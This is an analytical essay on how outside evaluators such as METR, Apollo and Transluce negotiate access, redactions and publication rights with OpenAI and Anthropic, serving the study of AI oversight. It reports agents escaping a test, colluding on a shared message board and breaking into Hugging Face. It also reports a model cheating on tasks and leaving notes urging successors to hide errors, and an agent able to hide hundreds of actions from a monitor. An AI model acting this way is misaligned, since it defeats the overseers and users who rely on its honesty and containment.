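5. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, over which the companies had no editorial control, according to posts by METR quoted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is over 300 pages long. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from a company actively looking for it.

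The private reports remain unpublished, and METR couldn't publish evidence that a company hadn't approved. In one case, METR worked around such limits by publishing a safety finding without all the evidence for it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so reading that text is a promising way to catch bad behaviour. METR based this finding partly on information about the models' architectures, which its summary leaves out, so readers can't check the reasoning behind it.

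Even when the evaluator writes every conclusion, companies can distort the picture by controlling which evidence is published. Suppose METR stages 100 attacks against each of two companies' monitoring systems, and one system misses 5 while the other misses 40. The first company will approve publication of its number, but the second may refuse. METR could still write that monitoring varies in quality, but the only published figure would be the flattering one. METR's progress report does make a similar comment. Combining four companies in one public report has a similar drawback, because readers may not be able to tell which company has the weak system, though it may also be why all four took part.

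### What OpenAI changed in the Hugging Face report

After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to investigate. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

OpenAI limited what METR's investigators could look into. They covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. OpenAI described the periods before and after the attack in a separate 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*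 (2026). METR didn't see that report before publication, and checking it was not part of METR's job.

Under the agreement, METR could always describe the general scope and terms of the engagement, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identifies several things that OpenAI removed or restricted:

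- METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and put curly brackets around the paraphrases, so readers can tell them from the agents' own words.
- OpenAI removed some background on how it had trained and used an unreleased model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack.
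- It also removed some quantities and part of one agent's name.

OpenAI gave intellectual property as the reason in each case. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

According to a notice on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report explicitly says so. The investigators stood by their substantive claims, but they wrote in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

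That footnote is probably the best evidence of what refusing payment does and doesn't achieve. METR had no fee to lose and still softened its approach to some degree to protect its access. Outsiders can't easily judge how much, because the draft is private and the footnote gives no examples. The published findings are still harsh. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared a message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI doesn't seem to have had any findings that significant removed. Changes of emphasis would be much harder to notice, but METR could have revealed them by publishing a list of the edits, as it had with its two reviews of Anthropic's report.

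The limits on scope probably kept more information from readers than the redactions did. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they worked together so readily, but METR couldn't pursue this because it was out of scope. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, METR had published a list of what such investigations need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that the list included a way to search a model's training data for similar behaviour.

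A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, required by law if companies refused. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, and had some reason to. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the team back twice after METR raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled its data and where it was incomplete. The last visit produced a fuller set of transcripts. So an evaluator can get more access by stating in its draft what is missing.

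METR and Redwood agreed to weaker terms for another job at OpenAI that summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from each group tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and they found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, with redactions that the evaluators weren't free to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Secrecy is easier to justify here because the details could help someone defeat the monitoring. But METR could have said that OpenAI had removed something without revealing what. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

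### METR's own tools

METR owns its tools because its employees write them and no client has commissioned them. It has released Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, as open-source software. Hawk builds on Inspect, a publicly funded evaluation framework, and at least one government unit uses it. METR has also released MALT, a dataset of examples in which models cheated on a test or deliberately did badly. The agent software that METR wraps around a model during tests is public too.

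METR is more cautious about releasing its tasks. It has published the code for some, including RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and keeps others private to keep them out of models' training data. Because METR owns the private tasks, it can run them on any company's model without asking other companies for permission.

Ownership also lets METR decide how to score its tests. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks to find its time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR published both figures and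 said that neither was a robust measurement. A sponsor that owned the test could have picked whichever figure suited it. The episode did little to test METR's independence, though, because OpenAI described similar misbehaviour in its own document on the model.

METR has to keep developers' secrets out of the tools it plans to release. The confidentiality policy it described in February 2026 sorts information into six levels, from public information to information that only a small internal group can see. Details of unreleased models are among the most restricted. Only the researchers evaluating such a model can see its output, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR shares its own methods, tasks and infrastructure more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work.

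METR separates its code in the same way. For each evaluation of an unreleased model, it makes a copy of its agent and analysis software that only the people on that project can open. Suppose they discover that the model can find the answers in a badly protected file, and they fix the harness. The fix belongs to METR and would help other evaluators, but releasing it immediately could reveal to alert readers that an unreleased model had just cheated in that way. METR could wait until the model is public and then add the fix to the open version.

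The policy also restricts what METR's staff can say informally. They shouldn't use non-public information when commenting on developers, and the policy warns that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can give information away. They also shouldn't say, except in an official statement, that no developer has a model close to some level of ability. These restrictions protect developers, and METR would get little access without them. But a METR researcher who saw something alarming in an unreleased model could warn people about it only under the publication terms METR had agreed with the developer.

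In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and others later probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR (2026) disclosed both incidents and believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### What refusing payment secures

METR took no payment for any of the work below, so money can't explain why the terms differ so much.

| Work | What the public got | What the developer controlled |
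|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | An account in March 2023 | Whether METR could disclose its findings |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | A report on four companies | Which non-public evidence METR could use |
| OpenAI's monitoring, summer 2026 | A broad summary | Redactions that METR couldn't disclose |
| Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | A detailed report | Scope, and redactions that METR could mention |
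| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Assessments that METR chooses to publish | Redactions in a few categories, which METR can explain |

Anthropic's terms are the best of these for the public. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees work at Anthropic using company hardware and that METR can publish without prior approval. In November, METR also agreed to carry out two assessments inside OpenAI.

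Refusing payment protects METR's ownership of its tools. A developer that hasn't paid for a test has no grounds to claim ownership of it, and METR can release Hawk or change a task without asking anyone. Refusing payment also means developers can't threaten to withhold it. They can still threaten to end access, which may matter more than a fee to an evaluator that studies unreleased models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" but know "that it comes at a cost".

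METR can test released models without the developer's help, but it rarely does. It lists 15 reports on the capabilities of particular models, and only three had no company involvement, all on Chinese models whose weights anyone could download. METR is also becoming more dependent on access, because it now thinks regular assessments of what goes on inside a company are more useful than a test at each public release. If Anthropic shut it out, METR could still run its tasks on the released versions of Claude, but it couldn't examine the internal agents and monitoring it considers most important.

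Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He also doubts METR's independence, quoting its admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like that would have to turn down the audit. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Gyges credits it for candour, but disclosing these ties doesn't make them less likely to influence METR's judgement. His point about authority seems right and would apply to any evaluator without legal authority, however it was funded.

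METR could have paid for the $400,000 of free credits in the Hugging Face investigation, which came to less than 1% of its recent commitments. But it couldn't have bought the unreleased model or the agents' raw reasoning. Barnes lists free access among the reasons that METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives". METR also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read much of the evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on that same model, and METR acknowledged that it couldn't rule out that the model had misled it.

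Donations have limits too, although money no longer seems to be METR's main constraint. Developers also want to hire most of the people who can do METR's work. In her earlier appeal, Barnes wrote that METR had to compete with developers' rising salaries and that fundraising partly determined whom it could hire. METR has since received the $71 million, but Business Standard reports that it is still struggling to find enough researchers.

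A second METR would face the same shortage and would have to win over donors and developers at about the same time. Donors want evidence that a group will get access, and developers want evidence that it is competent and can keep secrets. METR built that record over three years, starting with jobs whose results it had no right to publish. In October 2026 it was still the only evaluator with the highest level of access at Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

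## The right to publish findings: the agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and publish what they found. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to pace the development of AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman responded on 12 September by pledging "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and days later the company said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

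Access and publication are separate promises, and a developer can keep one without the other. OpenAI put conditions on publication almost at once. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a document that OpenAI released on 22 September, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts. Under her principles, a developer would get time to fix a fault before the evaluator published it, and could request redactions. Ahmad also wanted evaluators to test safety claims, which she defined as specific assertions about a model that evidence can support or refute. An example is the claim that the company's monitoring would detect the model trying to copy itself to another computer.

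A week later, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes their pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord did not specify how such reviews would work. Evaluators had set out their minimum conditions that month in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

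Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed on 30 September. Apollo tests models for scheming, which means covertly working against their developer to pursue goals the developer didn't intend. It welcomed the promises but warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

### What the companies asked for in October

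The terms the companies sought in the negotiations that followed were less generous than their promises. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff would take what they learned to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the embedded team as it worked and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second one at the same time. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

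This account relies on unnamed sources, but Reuters also saw a contract. Its wording, which developers already use with some evaluators, can bar an evaluator from including confidential information in a published report without the company's consent. Technology companies often impose similar terms on the firms they work with, but the clause gives a developer much more power over an embedded evaluator, which learns almost everything from the developer's own systems. If "confidential" means anything the company hasn't published, nearly every sentence of the report needs consent.

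Both companies replied to Reuters, and neither denied the story outright. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

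A right to approve a report is stronger than a right to redact it, because a company can block a report it must approve by doing nothing. To redact a report, it has to identify the passages it wants removed, and the rest is published. OpenAI's claim to hold only the weaker right is believable, but its "standard practice" had at least one recent exception. Two weeks after OpenAI's reply, CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research weren't free to disclose the redactions in their public summary of that summer's monitoring test.

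### Transluce: six weeks, and nothing on internal models

Transluce, a non-profit research lab and one of the four organisations in OpenAI's November programme, published the main terms of its pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine OpenAI's tests for whether its models deceive, manipulate or "reward hack" (get credit for a task without properly doing it). Transluce will assess these tests more than the models themselves. The quality of the tests matters because a model that passes a weak test for deception may still deceive people.

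Transluce will take no payment, but OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. The team can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' unedited chain of thought, many old transcripts and parts of OpenAI's safety documentation. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

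That record could be one of the more useful parts of the report. Suppose Transluce asks for the results of a deception test on five successive versions of a model and gets them for two. Readers would learn that three other sets of results exist that Transluce hasn't seen. They could then ask OpenAI why, which they couldn't do if the report described only the two.

Transluce has editorial control of the report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and may request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information". Transluce calls these requests, but it warns that they could limit the evidence it can share, so it presumably can't ignore them. It may tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

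The other restriction is harder to defend. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, however it words them. If OpenAI judged a model too dangerous to release, the public would never see Transluce's results on it. Internal models can also do harm. An unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. If METR had investigated that attack under Transluce's terms, it could have published results on only the remaining 5% or so.

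OpenAI has a fair reason to withhold some facts about an unreleased model, since competitors would like to know what it can do and when it will be released. But a report could, without revealing either, give the share of tests in which an unnamed internal model deceived its users. Transluce also doesn't explain what happens if OpenAI releases the model after the six weeks end. A sensible clause would let Transluce publish its results on the day of release.

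The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to this committee. The committee can compare the complete report with the published version and see whether OpenAI removed secret information or something embarrassing. That may discourage OpenAI's staff from asking for frivolous redactions. Transluce doesn't say whether the committee can overrule the executives, or how long it has to decide.

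### Apollo Research: reasons for redaction, and conversations with staff

Apollo's agreement is longer and gives it more explicit rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether a model's written reasoning would reveal it. Apollo has already worked with OpenAI on stress tests of training meant to prevent scheming, so it may judge methods it helped to study.

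Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and detection. Under the disclosure terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may also withhold material from Apollo if providing it isn't technically feasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material could look bad.

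The words "simply" and "merely" could allow a developer to remove an unfavourable finding if it also has another reason to do so. Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's scoring program gave a model full marks for a coding task even when the model had altered the tests meant to check its work. The finding is both unfavourable and a confidential detail of how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI could honestly cite confidentiality, and nobody outside the company could tell whether that had mattered more than the bad result. The rule would stop OpenAI from removing a bad result that contains no confidential detail, but many of the worst results will probably contain one.

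Apollo's right to explain the effect of redactions therefore helps readers more than the limit on OpenAI's reasons for redacting. Suppose a draft has 100 pieces of evidence, 10 of them damaging to the developer, and the developer has 6 of those removed along with 18 of the other 90. The published version has 76 pieces, 4 of them damaging, so the damaging share falls from 10% to about 5%. If the gaps are unmarked, readers will think the developer is about twice as safe as the evaluator found it to be. If the report marks all 24 gaps, readers at least know that about a quarter of the evidence is missing. If Apollo can also say that a serious conclusion rests mainly on removed evidence, readers know not to dismiss it just because the published evidence for it looks weak.

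The most unusual terms concern Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it may suggest names. It can publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

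Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring program for a week in August because it was slowing down training. Apollo would look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it found it, could report it, subject to redaction. If the records for that week were outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could state in its public report only that OpenAI hadn't confirmed something about its monitoring.

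This procedure has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong about what another team did and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as a finding. But checking facts doesn't require letting OpenAI choose whether to confirm them. Apollo could publish an uncorroborated statement, labeled as such, alongside OpenAI's response, as a newspaper would. OpenAI also learns from the request for confirmation that somebody has talked, and if only three people knew about the monitor, it can nearly identify the engineer.

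An employee whom OpenAI hasn't authorised has even less protection. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if such a person approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. People with something serious to report may well keep quiet, particularly since OpenAI had just fired three safety researchers over what it said they had told an outside collaborator.

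### METR at OpenAI, and Faculty at Anthropic

METR's November agreement with OpenAI is narrower than METR had asked for. In October METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, meaning behaviour a developer didn't intend, and of the worst outcomes it could plausibly lead to, but OpenAI agreed to an assessment of one training run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

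The run is OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. METR may test versions of the model saved along the way, read records of its attempts and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. The two have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

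A narrow scope limits what METR can publish even when the developer removes nothing, because METR can't find misbehaviour in a training run it never sees. The largest run is still a reasonable choice because it is a likely place for new kinds of misbehaviour to appear, and METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. But readers may wrongly take a good result from one run as a verdict on the whole company.

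Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. When Anthropic announced this in September, it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Reuters doesn't say whether Anthropic pays Faculty. A commercial firm would normally charge for such work, so Faculty may have a fee to lose as well as its access.

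If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new evaluator, it has the right to approve Faculty's reports. Anthropic justified this right by saying that newcomers need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. Newcomers probably do make more mistakes, but Anthropic could correct them by commenting on the draft, or publish a rebuttal if the evaluator wouldn't listen.

A power to approve reports also contradicts Amodei's promise of publication "without editorial control". It puts the most pressure on the evaluators least able to resist it, because Anthropic decides when a newcomer has earned the freedom METR already has. An evaluator hoping for that freedom has a reason to write a mild first report. Anthropic could reduce the problem by setting a date in the contract when the approval right ends, perhaps six months after work begins.

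### Who owns what evaluators write on site

Transluce's announcement does not specify who will own the tools, tests and code that its staff make inside OpenAI. The terms reported for Apollo, METR and Faculty don't settle ownership either. Goodfire, the fourth organisation in OpenAI's programme, brings a commercial platform, so it has the most obvious financial reason to have agreed ownership in writing.

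If the contracts don't cover ownership either, the legal default favours the evaluators, because their employees write the code. OpenAI isn't paying for Transluce's work, so it would have a weaker claim on it than on FrontierMath. But owning the copyright in a program may not help an evaluator much if it worked on the developer's devices, because it could be left without a copy. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, an escort accompanied the METR and Redwood researchers on site, and they worked on OpenAI's devices, which CNA reports "never left the premises". Transluce will also work on devices that OpenAI supplies.

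Say a Transluce researcher writes 300 lines of code that search transcripts for cases in which a model claimed to have run a test but hadn't. The method would be useful at any developer and reveals nothing about OpenAI. But the file might contain the names of internal systems, the format of OpenAI's records and a few sample transcripts. Someone could probably remove these in an afternoon, but Transluce would need a contractual right to have this done and to take the cleaned file away. In practice, that right matters more than a clause about who owns the file. Transluce hopes to embed staff at other developers too, and without the right it would have to rewrite the program at each one.

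Evaluators who bring their own tests may expose them to the developer. Transluce may run some of its own evaluations on OpenAI's models, and it has little to lose by using the many tools it already makes freely available. But its private test questions are no longer held out once it puts them on OpenAI's computers, and the published terms don't mention any promise by OpenAI not to train on them. Transluce could protect itself by writing new questions for the visit or by using an encrypted enclave like the one in the Google pilot.

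New test cases could also become part of OpenAI's routine testing. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's deception tests miss a certain kind of lie, the natural remedy is to write 50 examples of it and add them to the suite. OpenAI should be able to keep using those examples, but it needs only a permanent licence for that, not ownership. Transluce could then use the same examples to check Anthropic's tests.

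### Do trade secrets justify the developer's control?

The companies argue that the developer must decide what to remove from reports, because some of the evidence an embedded evaluator sees is commercially valuable and publishing it would harm the developer.

A developer can spend years and a great deal of money working out a model's design, its mix of training data or how to reward it during training. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Apollo, for example, has to look at the rewards to find out whether training rewards deception.

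But developers also protect information with little apparent commercial value. In October 2025 METR published a review of how OpenAI had assessed the risks of gpt-oss, its open-weight models. METR had earlier recommended that OpenAI give clear criteria for the thresholds in its safety framework, and it compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded. METR (2025) disclosed in a footnote that OpenAI asked it to remove the comparison because OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential. METR said its conclusions didn't change. Knowing how OpenAI had reworded its risk criteria would hardly have helped a competitor build a better model, but it would have told readers something about how OpenAI responds to criticism.

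Contract terms such as "non-public information" encourage this because they cover much more than trade secrets. Until the report is published, all of an embedded evaluator's findings are non-public.

The second premise combines different kinds of harm. Publication can help a competitor copy a method, which trade-secret law exists to prevent. It can also cost the developer customers, or give its opponents evidence in court. The second kind is a serious concern for OpenAI. In the week it announced the four agreements, California sued the company, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A report that confirmed some of them would hurt OpenAI without giving competitors useful technical knowledge. That harm would come from people learning the truth about the company's safety, which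 is the purpose of the report, so it can't justify removing anything.

Some disclosures create a security risk. If an evaluator finds a way for an agent to escape monitoring, publishing the details could help other agents or attackers use it. This is a good reason to delay publication until the developer has fixed the fault, but rarely a reason to keep the details secret forever.

Even if both premises hold for a particular passage, they show only that someone should check the report for trade secrets before it comes out, not that the developer should control what is published. That would follow only if nobody else could recognise the developer's secrets, or if the developer would judge fairly when a passage is both valuable and embarrassing. The developer knows best what a competitor would pay for, but it also has the strongest interest in calling an embarrassing passage valuable. It should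 therefore have the right to point out its secrets, but someone else should make the final decision in a dispute.

An independent referee could make that decision. It might work like this:

1. The developer receives the draft and has ten working days to mark any passage that it says would give away a trade secret. It explains in writing what a competitor could do with the information.
2. The evaluator either accepts the redaction or offers a version that keeps the finding and drops the secret.
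3. If they still disagree, a referee bound by confidentiality reads only the disputed passages and both explanations, and chooses a version.
4. The evaluator publishes anything the developer didn't mark in time, and notes each redaction and the reason for it.

Most disputes would probably end at the second step. Suppose Apollo writes in a draft that in 4% of 2 million training attempts, a model earned 0.3 points for passing tests it had tampered with. OpenAI could fairly object that the number of attempts and the size of the reward reveal how it trains its models. Apollo could instead write that training rewarded the model for tampering in about 4% of attempts. The public needs that figure, and a competitor can't do much with it.

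OpenAI has shown that such findings can be published safely. During training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its successors to hide errors from users. OpenAI published this itself, as UA.News notes in its article on Apollo.

The drawbacks of a referee are that one more outsider would learn some secrets and that the parties would have to find someone who understands the technology but doesn't work for a competitor. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a partial substitute because it will have the full Transluce report, but its members sit on the board of the foundation that controls the company. A former judge or patent examiner with a technical adviser would be more independent. Judges do something similar when they read a disputed document in private before deciding whether the other side may see it.

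The best argument for the developer's control is that a company that might lose a dispute over its secrets could respond by showing evaluators less, so that even a complete report would cover very little. No law cited in these negotiations obliges OpenAI to let Apollo in. This trade-off is real, but METR's terms at Anthropic, with broad access and narrow redaction rights, suggest that developers could accept less control without restricting access.

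Control over the report does almost nothing to stop an evaluator's staff from taking secrets to rivals. Someone who wanted to pass OpenAI's methods to a competitor wouldn't do it in a document that OpenAI reads before publication. Confidentiality agreements, supervised devices and waiting periods before staff can join a competitor address the risk much more directly. OpenAI's protocols for the programme, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include sections on a secure on-site environment and "cool off periods".

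Banning evaluators from working at two developers at once to prevent leaks would have serious drawbacks, because few organisations can do this work and comparing developers is one of the most useful things they do. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither company seems to have insisted on a ban covering whole organisations. Each could still ask METR to send people who are not working at the other.

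### "Employee-like access"

The sharpest criticism of the November agreements came from people who had recently worked at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. Boise State Public Radio quotes him calling Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as an employee and aren't "hired to do a specific job". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled seeing evaluators negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

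Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but the terms show that their main claim is right. Transluce itself writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Interviews help evaluators find out what they have overlooked, and Slack messages would show them what employees tell one another when no evaluator is present. An evaluator without either depends on documents that OpenAI has selected, and may not know enough to ask for others.

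Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company approves the members of some teams, chooses whom they may speak to, and gives each evaluator different terms. Some of the differences make sense, because someone who studies a training run needs different files from someone who reviews tests. But Apollo's disclosure terms, as Zvi quotes them, contain no ban on publishing results about internal-only models, and nothing about Transluce's work explains why it should have one.

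Zvi objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He still thinks the programme is better than nothing. So does the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who called METR's scope extremely narrow but described the four agreements as reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

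OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time" and to share what it learned so that the industry could establish best practices. OpenAI added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm things they have learned informally.

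The industry has no agreed standard, although Transluce will report its working conditions against AEF-1, a set of minimum terms from the AI Evaluator Forum. The lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI's evaluators can't read Slack, because "employee-like" access can be measured against what OpenAI's employees can see, and OpenAI knows that better than anyone. The company also had experience with this kind of agreement. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described its approach to outside assessments and said they helped to protect against blind spots.

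The reply is more persuasive about publication. "Editorial independence" could mean only that evaluators choose their own conclusions, or also that they choose which evidence to publish. Developers and evaluators have never settled how long a company may hold a report or what counts as confidential. OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce let the evaluators choose their conclusions but give them only partial control over which evidence they publish. These terms are close to what Ahmad's document offered on 22 September, but well short of what most people would have understood from what Altman said ten days earlier.

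OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord calls for so little detail. The next evidence of whether OpenAI will give evaluators more should come in early 2027, when it and Transluce intend to run a second assessment. They plan for it to last about eight weeks and to include more models, deeper access to the company's tests, and information on how the results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

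## Tools paid for with public money: Inspect and US federal contract rules

A government that builds a safety tool with its own staff can publish it without a developer's permission. The UK's AI Security Institute did so in May 2024 with Inspect, a harness that several other evaluators now use. The institute has kept many of its test questions and some of its results private.

### How Inspect works

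A test in Inspect consists of a dataset, one or more solvers and a scorer. The AI Security Institute's documentation, *Inspect*, illustrates these parts with a test of whether a model can keep track of what people in a story know.

The dataset is a table of questions and correct answers. In one row, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to the pantry after Noah has left, and the model must say where Hannah will look for it. The correct answer is "pantry". The solvers are the steps that get an answer from the model. Here they prompt it to reason step by step, collect its reply, and then have it criticise and improve that reply. The scorer marks the result, using a second model in this test to judge whether the answer means "pantry", since the first may well reply in a whole sentence.

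An evaluator can change one part without changing the others. To run the same test on another developer's model, the evaluator changes the model's name in the command. In a hacking test, the evaluator can give the model tools inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the model's code shouldn't be able to damage anything outside it. Inspect logs every run, so a reviewer can check whether the model got an answer wrong or the scorer marked it incorrectly.

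The questions are separate from the software, so the institute can publish the software without releasing the questions. The same code can run both the sweater test, which is on the institute's website, and a secret test about toxins.

### What the open licence allows

Inspect has the MIT licence, according to its download page, the AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). Anyone may use, copy, change and sell the software, which comes without a warranty, if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. A developer could build Inspect into a closed commercial product, which copyleft terms like those on the code in SWE-bench Pro wouldn't allow. The licence doesn't require users to publish their scores.

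The institute kept ownership when it chose this licence. Under British law, the Crown owns the copyright in what civil servants write as part of their duties. Outside contributors normally keep the copyright in their additions and license them on the same terms.

OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) says that the institute chose open source to build trust and encourage participation. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. The institute is promoting its own product here, but an evaluator has little reason to replace working software unless the new software is better.

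The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses Inspect Evals, a companion collection of ready-made tests. So do METR and RAND, according to Arcadia Impact, which manages the collection. In June 2026 the institute also released a guide to the rest of its testing infrastructure, with code for some of it. The guide covers how to contain untrusted programs and track what researchers spend on models.

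### What the institute keeps private

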